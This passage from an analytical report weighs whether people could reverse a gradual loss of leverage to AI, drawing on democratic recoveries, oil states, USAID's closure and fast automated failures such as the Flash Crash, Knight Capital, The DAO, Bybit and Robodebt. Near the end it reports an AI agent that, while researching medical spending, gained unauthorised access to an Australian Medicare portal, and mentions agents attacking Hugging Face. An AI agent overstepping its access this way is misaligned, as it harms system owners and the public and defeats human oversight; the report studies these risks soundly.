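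This is a conceptual model without data on AI in government. Nothing in the equation can make *C* rise, so it can't explain why recovery should be possible above a threshold and impossible below it, and Sahoo has to assume the threshold separately. The parameters come from research on subjects such as outsourcing and forgotten skills. Sahoo offers a series on US federal spending as validation, but it doesn't measure AI either. In that series, $150 billion is about 86 per cent of federal spending in 2007, when the total was actually over $2.5 trillion.

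A threshold of this kind is still plausible. If new experts have to learn from experienced ones, a ministry whose last experts have retired can't recover just by restoring its old budget. But Sahoo's dates shouldn't be treated as forecasts.

### Resistance while people still have leverage

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence mostly leads to losing more. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account leaves out negative feedback, meaning reactions that slow or reverse the process. People organise when a technology threatens them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. AI will often displace skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did.

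Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ, so a single worldwide slide into powerlessness seems unlikely to him. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could change society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives, and calls this a *social singularity*. This is a serious objection because people who act on a forecast still have the leverage they expect to lose. In the transfer example, they would have about 21 if they acted after one year, but less than 8 after four.

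Resistance may still fail. Jedlička concedes that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently, and that machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues had already addressed part of his argument, warning that the more profit companies lose by following rules that limit AI, the stronger their incentive to evade those rules. If some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Differences between countries therefore help only if the cautious ones can withstand pressure from the others.

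Neither side estimates how strong these forces are. If resistance made people's leverage halve every six years instead of every two, the transfer would last 9.5 years, but the state would still eventually stop paying unless people used the extra time to secure a right. Jedlička makes a good case that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely, but does not show that the opposition would win.

### Whether loyal AI advisers would warn people in time

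AI that can do most human work should also be able to explain to people what they are about to lose. The argument is that if everyone had a competent and loyal AI adviser, people would notice the danger early and could act together before it was too late. A slow decline would then help them by leaving plenty of time. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since their proposed remedies include AI delegates that speak for people and better tools for forecasting and bargaining.

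Advisers could shorten reaction time. Suppose people need 18 months to notice that their leverage is falling, two years to agree on a demand and six months to press it. After these four years, their leverage is worth 7.5 and the transfer is lost. If advisers cut the first step to a month and the second to a year, people act after 19 months, when their leverage is still worth about 17.

Advisers could also make threats more credible. Many people will join a strike only if enough others do, and advisers could collect millions of conditional pledges in a day. Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, attributes the rise and fall of the revolutionary threat to how well citizens coordinate. Better coordination would raise *q*, and if *q* rose above 0.56, the elite's promises would be credible again.

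There are at least four difficulties with relying on advisers:

- Coordination can't replace leverage. If two million people strike and machines already do their work, nothing stops.
- Good advice to each person can be bad for everyone. A loyal adviser would tell the owner of a haulage firm to replace the drivers as long as rival firms were doing so. The valley's households lost their oil dealer in much the same way, although every agent served its household well.
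- Governments and companies would have advisers too, possibly better ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect states with advanced AI to be able to predict unrest and stop it before it has any effect.
- Somebody has to keep the advisers loyal. The companies that supply them may profit from the very changes that the advisers should warn about.

Advisers might solve the second difficulty if they could bind their clients to a joint agreement in which each owner kept the drivers as long as the others did. The first is harder, because no adviser can give people back something to withhold. Loyal advisers therefore weaken the claim that people won't notice in time much more than the claim that lost leverage can't be won back. They would make a difference only if people used them and acted on their warnings while the economy and the state still needed human work.

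## Whether lost political power and dismantled institutions have been restored

No population has yet lost its leverage to AI, so arguments about whether such a loss could be reversed have to rely on other kinds of loss. People have often lost political power to coups, occupying armies and elected leaders who removed the checks on themselves. How often they regained it, and how, is some evidence on whether a late reaction can still work. Oil states are also relevant because their governments already depend less on what citizens earn and pay in tax.

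### How often countries recover

The largest record comes from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which asks thousands of country experts to rate political institutions. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) used V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy to find declines between 1900 and 2022 that countries soon reversed.

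A decline begins when a country's score drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total drop reaches 0.10. It ends when the score clearly turns upward or stays flat for five years. If a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years after the decline ends, Nord and colleagues treat the decline and the rise as one episode, a "democratic turnaround".

They found 98 turnarounds in 65 countries, or 48 per cent of the 204 declines that had finished by then. The share was 42 per cent before 1994 (66 of 158) and 70 per cent afterwards (32 of 46). Jezebel's *Study* quotes slightly higher figures from the version published in 2025, of 52 per cent overall and 73 per cent for the last 30 years.

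The rise over time is less certain than it looks, because another 40 declines were still going on in 2022. If none of them is reversed, the recent share will be 37 per cent (32 of 86), lower than the earlier one. Nord and colleagues suggest that about 28 of the 40 could be reversed if the recent trend continues. That may be optimistic, since declines that end quickly are counted first and the more persistent ones have not yet been counted.

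Recovery was usually complete. In 68 cases the country returned to within 0.10 of its old score, a *U-turn* in the strict sense. In 23 it ended up at least 0.10 higher, and in seven at least 0.10 lower. Of the 44 turnarounds that began in democracies, 39 passed through a period of autocracy, and almost all of these countries became democracies again.

On average, the score fell by 0.24 over 2.9 years, stayed low for 2.4 years and then rose by 0.27 over 3.7 years. Nord and colleagues point out that getting back to the earlier level took twice as long as the fall. Much of the difference comes from the flat period, when opponents were still organising or waiting for an opportunity. Once the score began to rise, it rose nearly as fast per year as it had fallen.

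### Why other counts find so little recovery

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, used the same data and reached a much bleaker conclusion. They first object that a country can make a "democratic" turnaround without ever being a democracy. Of the 68 U-turns, 36 began and ended with a score below 0.5, their threshold for democracy. Among countries that had returned to democracy, they then checked whether the score stayed within 0.05 of its new level for the next five years. Before 1994, about 82 per cent passed this test. Since then only Mali and Malawi have passed, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

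Bianchi and colleagues give the recent success rate as 10.5 per cent, which doesn't quite fit their own counts. They list 21 recent cases, five of which ended too late to judge, and two successes out of the remaining 16 would be 12.5 per cent. The difference hardly matters because both rates are very low.

Nord and colleagues require a recovery to begin within five years, while Bianchi and colleagues require it to last for five years. Their thresholds also differ. Suppose a country's score falls from 0.70 to 0.45, climbs back to 0.68 and slips to 0.62 four years later. Nord and colleagues would count this as a full recovery, and the later slip would be too small to count as a new decline. Bianchi and colleagues would count the recovery as failed.

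| Count | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nord and colleagues | A rise of at least 0.10 that begins within five years of the decline's end | 32 of 46 finished declines since 1994 |
| Bianchi and colleagues | A return to democracy, with a loss of no more than 0.05 in the next five years | 2 countries since 1994 |
| Somer and McCoy | A return to the original quality of democracy, held for at least five years | 1 of 25 countries since 1990 |

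The last row is from *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026). They count four full recoveries, but those in Guatemala, Poland and Czechia were too recent to meet the five-year condition. The fourth, in Sri Lanka, is their one lasting success, but Bianchi and colleagues use it as an example of how hard recovery is. After Sri Lankans voted out President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015, his loyalists obstructed reform from inside the state, and in 2018 his successor tried to make him prime minister. Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency the next year.

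The stricter test is also biased, because it starts when the score stops rising. That point is near a peak almost by definition, so some later decline is likely. But the same rule applied before 1994, when most recoveries passed. A better explanation for part of the contrast is that the earlier period includes countries such as the Netherlands, which regained their institutions when a foreign occupation ended. Restoring a parliament that an invader closed is probably easier than repairing courts that an elected government has filled with its supporters.

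Later events partly support the pessimists. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* names eight countries that V-Dem researchers had presented as examples of reversed democratic decline. According to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, two of them, Moldova and Slovenia, were declining again by 2025. South Korea had declined again and nearly recovered. Of the 44 countries in decline that year, 20 were losing recent democratic gains.

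The more generous count is in one respect more relevant to late reactions, because a country that recovers and then declines again has still shown that people could reverse the first decline. But if recoveries rarely last, people have to reverse the decline again and again, and each time they may start with weaker courts and a more cynical public. Bianchi and colleagues fear such a downward spiral, though they present it as a possibility and haven't measured it.

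### The ten-year limit and Hungary

V-Dem reports in a 2025 policy brief that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no country whose democracy broke down has regained its earlier level of democracy after declining for more than ten years. Successful recoveries began within about five years of the start of the decline, or roughly one election cycle. V-Dem concludes that reversal becomes "close to impossible" after a decade.

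This seems to be direct evidence that the window for correction closes over time, with two caveats. First, the five-year rule excludes slow recoveries. Argentina's return to democracy after its last military dictatorship ended in 1983 doesn't count, because six years passed between the end of the decline and the start of the rise. Second, a leader who lasts ten years may have been hard to remove from the first day, in which case the passage of time didn't close the window.

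Hungary is now a test of how far such losses can be reversed. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party took power in 2010, and the democratic constitutional order fell apart within three years, according to Social Europe's *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (2026). V-Dem has classed the country as an autocracy since 2018, and ranked its decline as the largest of the ongoing declines that did not follow a recent improvement. On 8 April 2026, Somer and McCoy still listed Hungary among the countries where democracy was eroding. Four days later, Orbán lost an election to Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider.

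Magyar's party won 141 of 199 seats, according to AP's *Ministers take office in Hungary’s first non-Orbán government in 16 years* (2026). This gave it the two-thirds majority that Orbán had used to build his system, and so the power to change the constitution alone. With nine fewer seats, it would have won the election without that power. The Irish Times' *The dismantling of Viktor Orban’s Hungary* (2026) reports that by July the party had amended the constitution to remove the president, an Orbán ally, and had taken the public broadcaster's news off the air pending an overhaul.

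In Poland, the opposition won in 2023 after eight years out of power, but the president could veto its reforms, and the Constitutional Tribunal, which the previous government had packed, could block them. In 2025 another candidate backed by the previous ruling party won the presidency. Voters in both Poland and Hungary removed a government that had entrenched itself, but the Hungarian winners could undo the entrenchment quickly because they happened to clear the threshold that protected it.

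Hungary was still able to change its government after sixteen years under Orbán, but it is too early to call its institutions restored. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, calls the new government's first four months good news overall, but expects a long struggle to recover public assets because the old government had made much of its corruption legal. The Irish Times reports that even some firm opponents of Orbán wonder whether his successor, Magyar, is going too far too fast. A government that follows every rule may be unable to remove loyalists of the old one, but breaking rules to remove them can damage the rule of law.

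### How people regained power

Foreign armies restored the previous political system in some of the clearest cases, including Denmark after 1945 and Kuwait after the Iraqi occupation. In recent decades, recovery has usually depended on elections. V-Dem says that protecting the integrity of elections helped in almost half of all U-turns (democratic declines that were later reversed) from 2000 to 2023. Opposition parties did best when they united early. Independent courts helped where they had resisted capture, but legislatures could do little once a decline had begun. Mass protests contributed to recovery in many countries but sometimes led to more repression.

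Outside pressure also helped, but only where a strong domestic opposition already existed. In Hungary, the EU had frozen about €16 billion over rule-of-law breaches while the economy stagnated. This gave voters a reason to want change and gives the new government a reason to carry out reforms.

Strikes are less prominent in these studies than the argument about labour might suggest, but one was part of a prominent failure. In Venezuela, opponents of President Hugo Chávez tried a coup, mass protests and a general strike in 2002 and 2003, and Somer and McCoy note that none of them removed him. The strike shut down much of the oil industry for about two months. This gave the workers enormous leverage at first, but the government dismissed around 18,000 workers at the state oil company, brought in replacements and restarted production.

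### Whether oil income makes governments less answerable

Oil states offer a partial test of whether depending on their people keeps governments answerable to them. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, by the political scientist Michael Ross (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. After adjusting for income and other differences, Ross found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later than those that relied less. The pattern also held outside the Middle East.

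Ross found tentative support for three explanations. Oil governments can keep taxes low and spending high, which weakens demands for a say in government. They can afford larger security forces. Oil also employs few people, so it doesn't move the population into the industrial and service jobs where workers have often learned to organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Countries that rely on oil may differ from others in ways that a comparison between countries can't capture. An authoritarian government that ruins every other industry, for example, will end up relying on oil. Haber and Menaldo instead used data going back as far as 1800 to compare each country with itself before it had oil. They also compared its path with those of neighbours that had few resources. They found no general tendency for resource income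 to make countries more authoritarian, and some of their tests suggested the opposite.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that a single average over two centuries hides a change in the 1970s. Before that, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the income. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil has made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. This is fairly persuasive, because oil should weaken citizens' leverage only if the money reaches the state. But they chose the dividing date after the disagreement had begun, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

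Whether democracy comes before or after oil wealth also seems to matter. Norway was a stable democracy with an effective tax system before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one. Its citizens already had the lasting rights that, in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people should secure before their leverage fades. One country can't prove that the order matters, and Norway still taxes its citizens heavily, so its government never stopped depending on them for revenue.

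### The closure of USAID

Elected leaders can also dismantle an institution faster than anyone can review the decision. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran most American foreign aid and employed more than 10,000 people. Somer and McCoy mention its closure only indirectly, when they describe how the administration in early 2025 was closing agencies that Congress had created and not spending money that Congress had approved. USAID's closure overlapped with the court cases about it.

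| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | President Trump orders a 90-day pause in foreign development aid |
| 3 February | The agency closes its headquarters to staff, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio becomes its acting head |
| 7 February | Judge Carl Nichols temporarily stops the agency from putting 2,200 employees on leave |
| 13 February | Judge Amir Ali temporarily orders the government to resume funding for existing contracts and grants |
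| 21 February | Nichols lifts his order |
| 26 February | The government says it is ending about 5,800 of the agency's contracts and grants |
| 10 March | Ali orders payment for work done before 13 February, but doesn't revive the cancelled contracts |
| 18 March | Judge Theodore Chuang rules that the closure probably violated the Constitution, and orders the agency to restore employees' computer access |
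| 28 March | An appeals court suspends Chuang's order, and the agency tells nearly all remaining staff that their jobs will end |
| 1 July | The State Department takes over the remaining programmes |

The government argued that the president directs foreign policy and could reorganise how the country delivers aid. It also argued that employees and contractors should have taken their complaints to the tribunals that handle such disputes. Rubio said the cancelled programmes, 83 per cent of the total, had spent tens of billions of dollars in ways that didn't serve American interests and sometimes harmed them. In July, Congress approved part of the change by cancelling nearly $8 billion in foreign aid.

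The challengers replied that Congress had established the agency by law and only Congress could abolish it. They won several early rulings but did worse on appeal. In August, a divided appeals court held that the aid groups had no right to sue over the withheld money. On 26 September, the Supreme Court let the government hold back about $4 billion, four days before the authority to spend it was due to expire.

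Money for completed work was the easiest to restore, since the government could still pay old invoices. Contracts were harder to restore because organisations had already dismissed staff and closed offices. The agency's famine warning network went offline in January and came back around the middle of the year. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which had collected household data in about 90 countries, lost their American funding. The Gates Foundation later paid to finish some surveys that were already under way, but a survey missed in one year cannot be carried out for that year later.

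The first court order came four days after the headquarters closed, which is very quick. Nichols withdrew it after two weeks because he was no longer convinced that the employees faced irreparable harm, and higher courts later sided with the government on other points. Faster judges might have produced the same result, but delay did reduce what a victory could have restored. An order to reopen the agency could have restored a great deal on 4 February but much less in July, when most of the staff had left or were about to. A future Congress could create a similar agency, but it would have to hire and train people again.

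### Where governments need less human work

These recoveries are strong evidence against the broad claim that people can't regain lost political power, but much weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which is about people whose work no longer matters. In nearly all of the recoveries, the government still needed people to staff its offices, fill its army and pay its taxes.

Some means of recovery would probably weaken sooner than others, starting with strikes and defections by soldiers and officials. Elections don't depend on voters' labour, but leaders who lose them leave office partly because police, civil servants and businesses might otherwise stop cooperating. Venezuela's opposition won two thirds of the legislature in 2015 but gained little power, because a Supreme Court loyal to the government then stripped the legislature of most of its authority.

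Pressure from abroad may last longer than pressure from a country's own citizens. The EU's freeze on funds for Hungary would have hurt Orbán's government even if no Hungarian had been able to strike. But outside pressure depends on at least some powerful states remaining answerable to their own people, so it offers less protection if every country loses that accountability at about the same time.

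Oil is the closest comparison. AI could have a larger effect than oil because it could replace work as well as tax revenue, but its effect could also be smaller. A government can seize an oil field, whereas income from AI might be spread across many companies that the government would have to tax and keep on its side. Those companies could become a check on the state, although they would act in their owners' interests and not necessarily the public's.

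A more direct test would be to follow the same countries over time and check whether recoveries become rarer as governments rely less on wage taxes and large armies. Both kinds of reliance change slowly and unevenly, so the first signs might appear in small, rich states with automated security forces. Nord and colleagues' method would detect a missing recovery only five years after the decline had ended. By then, people in other countries might have lost some of the same leverage.

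## What late correction restored after fast automated failures

Democracies that recovered usually had years to do so. Automated systems have caused large losses in minutes, before anyone could decide how to respond, and people later reversed only some of those losses. Two pairs of cases, one from stock markets and one from cryptocurrencies, are useful to compare because the failures were similarly fast but had different chances of being reversed. Two Australian cases add a failure that lasted years and one that involved a modern AI agent.

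### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary.

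At 2.32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The same company had once needed more than five hours to sell as many. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and then began reselling them to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one stretch of 14 seconds, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

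At 2:45:28, about four and a half minutes into the steepest part of the fall, the futures exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose, even though the program kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically, and staff had to check whether the prices were real before restarting them. Some firms withdrew altogether. With so few buyers and sellers left, some orders were matched with placeholder quotes of a penny or $100,000 that nobody had meant to honour. Firms returned as they finished checking, and by about 3 p.m. most prices were normal again. The Dow Jones index closed down 3.2 per cent, according to testimony from the SEC's chairman, a bad but not disastrous day. Nobody could have reacted within those 14 seconds, but a reaction of about 15 minutes was still soon enough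 because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares had fallen.

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator, cancelled every trade made at a price at least 60 per cent away from the security's 2.40 pm price. They cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, but left many more trades at badly depressed prices in place (FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*).

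The cut-off could leave an investor who sold at a lower price better off than one who sold at a higher price. Suppose two investors each held a share worth $40 at 2.40, with a standing order to sell if the price dropped. One sold at $15, 62.5 per cent down, and got the share back. The other sold at $17, 57.5 per cent down, and lost $23 for good.

The prospect of cancellation may even have deepened the crash by giving some firms a reason to stop trading when the market most needed them. Some firms told investigators they had worried, among other things, that exchanges would cancel half of a deal. A firm that buys a share at $15 and sells it at $20 has made $5. If the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the firm owes somebody a share it doesn't have.

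### Knight Capital

Twelve days after the crash, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) called for trade cancellations to become more consistent and predictable. That September the SEC approved fixed limits, under which exchanges would cancel only trades at least 30 per cent away from a reference price in an event affecting more than 20 stocks. Two years later this rule determined which trades by Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, could be cancelled.

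Knight had installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August 2012 the error activated an old function that did not detect when an order had been filled. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the system sent millions of orders into the market over 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders, resulting in over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the SEC's count, Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

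*Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) reports that Knight's computers sent staff dozens of error messages before the faulty orders went out. The first came at about 8.01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff searched for the fault while the system kept sending orders. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that Knight's risk monitor had no link to its order system, so breaching the firm's own limits didn't stop the orders. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which spread the fault to those servers.

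The exchanges applied the 30 per cent rule and cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight reportedly asked for more cancellations, but the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, declined to make an exception. The firm had to take a loss selling what it had bought. It survived because investors put in $400 million five days later in return for most of the company, and it merged with a rival the next year.

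US share trades then took three business days to settle. In both 2010 and 2012, the exchanges made their decision before the shares and money had changed hands, so they could have cancelled far more of Knight's trades than they did. One reason not to was that most of Knight's counterparties had traded at believable prices and could reasonably claim to have relied on them, unlike a buyer who gets a $40 share for a penny. Many had probably traded again since. Letting a firm cancel its own expensive mistakes also arguably gives it less reason to prevent them.

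After the Knight failure, the market was working normally within the day, but the losses to Knight's shareholders became irreversible within 45 minutes, partly because of a rule that regulators had written to make correction fairer.

### The DAO and Bybit

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that thousands of computers keep in agreement). In spring 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million. On 17 June somebody exploited a flaw in the program and moved about 3.6 million ether into their own account within hours. People noticed the same day. According to the SEC's 2017 report on the fund, The DAO's code kept the thief from moving the ether again for 27 days.

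The Ethereum community used all of that time and more. Developers first proposed a modest software change to block the thief's account. In late June, researchers found that the change would let attackers clog the network cheaply, and the developers dropped it shortly before it was due to take effect. They then proposed a *hard fork*, a change in the ledger's rules that works only if users install the new software. It would move all of The DAO's ether, including the stolen part, into an account from which investors could withdraw what they had put in. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87 per cent of the votes were in favour, but the voters held only about 5 per cent of all ether.

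The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. The 27 days had run out by then, but to pay the ether out, the thief would have needed a formal proposal with its own debating period. The community would probably have failed if it had been limited to its first idea.

Some users objected that a ledger protects nobody if a majority can move one person's balance. They kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the thief still held the coins. The investors got their money back on the new ledger, and Ethereum has had a rival with the same early history ever since.

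On 21 February 2025, thieves took ether and related tokens worth about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit's staff had approved what looked on their screens like a routine transfer. Ben Zhou, the chief executive, publicly confirmed the theft within about two hours, so detection was at least as quick as in 2016. But the thieves had full control of the ether as soon as the transfer went through, and they quickly began splitting it among many accounts.

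Several people in the industry called on Ethereum to roll back the ledger to its state before the theft. Tim Beiko, who coordinates Ethereum's core developers, explained why they wouldn't:

- The transfer had genuine signatures and broke none of the network's rules. In 2016 there had been one faulty program whose balance the developers could move.
- The stolen ether was already on the move, so a change that targeted particular accounts would have had to chase it.
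- A full rollback would also erase everybody else's transactions since the theft. Someone who had just sold ether for dollars would get the ether back and keep the dollars.

The 2016 fork had left unrelated transactions alone, so it offered no precedent for a rollback. Ethereum was also far busier by 2025, with over a million transactions a day, and even a rollback that began two hours after the theft would have erased tens of thousands of them. The city's chain of flats posed the same difficulty over a longer period.

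Bybit instead replaced the stolen ether by borrowing and buying more, and announced within three days that it again held enough to cover every customer's deposit. The thieves kept most of the proceeds. In April, Zhou reported that only about 4 per cent of the stolen funds had been frozen and that investigators had lost track of more than a quarter.

The waiting period may not explain the whole difference between the two thefts, because the cases also differed in other ways. The DAO held about one-seventh of all ether, and Ethereum was less than a year old, so its users had a strong motive to intervene and were few enough to agree. Bybit lost less than half a per cent of the supply. A better comparison is between the ether that got away in the Bybit theft and another token that the same thieves took from Bybit on the same day. Holders could convert that token, which made up about $43 million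 of the haul, into ether only after eight hours. Its operators halted the conversion and recovered all of it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did its damage over years, and the people who could have stopped it had the information to do so almost from the start. From 2015, the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the scheme spread that total evenly over the year.

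Averaging gives the wrong result for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earns 1,300 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging gives her an income of 650 dollars in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 150, the scheme's calculation shows that she was overpaid by 250 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She gets a bill for 3,250 dollars that she doesn't owe.

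Staff had previously looked into such mismatches themselves, for instance by asking employers. When the scheme went online in 2016, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Automation raised the number of reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week, but answering each one still took a person as long as before, and often longer.

Government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that an averaged debt had no legal basis. The government kept the scheme unchanged and didn't appeal, so no court considered the question and the ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. When Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to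 decide. The government didn't stop raising debts on averaging alone until November 2019, days before it conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

Recipients who fought hard enough could sometimes get errors in their own cases corrected, but they had almost no collective control over Robodebt. Those corrections helped the scheme survive, because each one removed a case that might have ended it. Ministers could have stopped the scheme on any day of those four years, so it would be a stretch to say that the government had lost control. Robodebt is better evidence that a reversible error can persist when the people who can reverse it don't want to.

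The money was comparatively easy to return. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy, approving a class action settlement, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid what it had collected, mostly from July 2020 onward, and cancelled the remaining debts. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In 2025, after a public inquiry revealed more about what officials had known, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

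That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in 2023. It heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts, and the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was confident there had been other such deaths. Many witnesses described years of fear and shame. Holmes didn't recommend a general compensation scheme, and thought raising benefits would be a better use of the money. A refund in 2017 would have come too late for some people as well, but it would have spared everyone who received a notice over the next two and a half years.

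### The Medicare files

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament that November to reconstruct what followed.

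The government's systems didn't detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found it in a review of billions of past agent runs, which it began after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. It had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They had started repairs by the 14th and confirmed the weakness on the 15th. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

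The agency confirmed the breach 88 days after it happened. OpenAI recorded the breach after 54 days and took another 29 to tell anyone. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed those 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". The agency took the remaining five days to read the email and do its own validation.

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in. The agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and ministers called the impact minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare* reports that the government has since permanently shut the portal and is moving its public data to a better-protected site.

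Even a warning on the same morning would have come too late to protect the files, because nobody can take back what an outsider has already read. The delay mattered because it left the weakness open to other intruders for almost three months. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that is roughly right, the day and a half that the email went unread was already too long. Early evidence pointed to no wider compromise, but that seems to be due more to luck than to timely correction.

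On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The recommendations create no duty by themselves, and the government plans to introduce a law in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54, since OpenAI can't report what it hasn't noticed. The government didn't publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't check how much harm the delay caused.

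### Why some losses came back

| Case | Time to harm | Time to detection | Time to action | Restored | Not restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | About 4.5 minutes | At once, by software | Pause at once, cancellations after the close | Most prices, over 20,000 trades | Losses on trades less than 60% off |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | Warnings before trading began, but nobody acted | 45 minutes | Trades in six stocks | Over $460 million |
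| The DAO, 2016 | Hours | Same day | 33 days | Investors' ether | A single agreed ledger |
| Bybit, 2025 | One transfer | Within about two hours | Deposits covered in three days, no rollback | Customers' deposits, with new money | Most of the stolen ether |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Months to years | Legal advice in 2014, tribunal ruling in 2017 | Halt in November 2019, refunds mostly from July 2020 | A$751 million in payments | Lives, health and years of worry |
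| Medicare portal, 2026 | About an hour | 54 days for OpenAI, 84 for the agency | Repairs under way by day 87 | Security of the data, on a new site | Confidentiality of the files |

Speed is a poor guide to which losses people managed to undo. Knight's fault lasted ten times as long as the steepest part of the Flash Crash, and people recovered far less of what was lost. The DAO's users recovered nearly everything, though it took them 33 days. Bybit's staff couldn't retrieve the stolen ether even though they knew about the theft within hours.

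In both pairs, the location of the lost assets when people were ready to act mattered more than how quickly they responded. The DAO's ether was still in one account. In the stock market, the exchanges could cancel unsettled trades on both occasions, but they used that power in full only where prices were so absurd that few people could claim to have relied on them. Once others had traded at believable prices or spent the money, undoing the error would have moved the loss to them. Bybit's ether was out of reach from the first minute, and with each hour a reversal would have affected more bystanders.

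This fits the claim that delay threatens control mainly where effects are irreversible or self-entrenching, but it also makes the claim harder to apply in advance, because how long each outcome stayed reversible depended largely on rules and on people's willingness to use them. A trade 40 per cent away from its normal price stood in 2010, but the exchanges would have cancelled it under the limits in force by 2012. Stolen ether could be recovered only from an account with a waiting period. Robodebt is the clearest case where the willingness to correct was missing.

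These six cases can't show how often late correction works. About half ended well because the pairs were chosen for their different endings. All six are also well documented, partly because they were large or embarrassing. Small errors that somebody reversed the same day rarely lead to an official report, and errors that nobody finds never do. The Medicare breach would probably still be undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't searched its old records because of a different attack.

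## Whether actions taken by AI systems can be built to be undone

Developers can give people extra time to correct an AI agent, much as The DAO's waiting period did for its investors. Developers can save the earlier state, record who changed what, delay an effect, or prepare a second action that compensates for the first. Programmers used all four methods long before AI agents existed.

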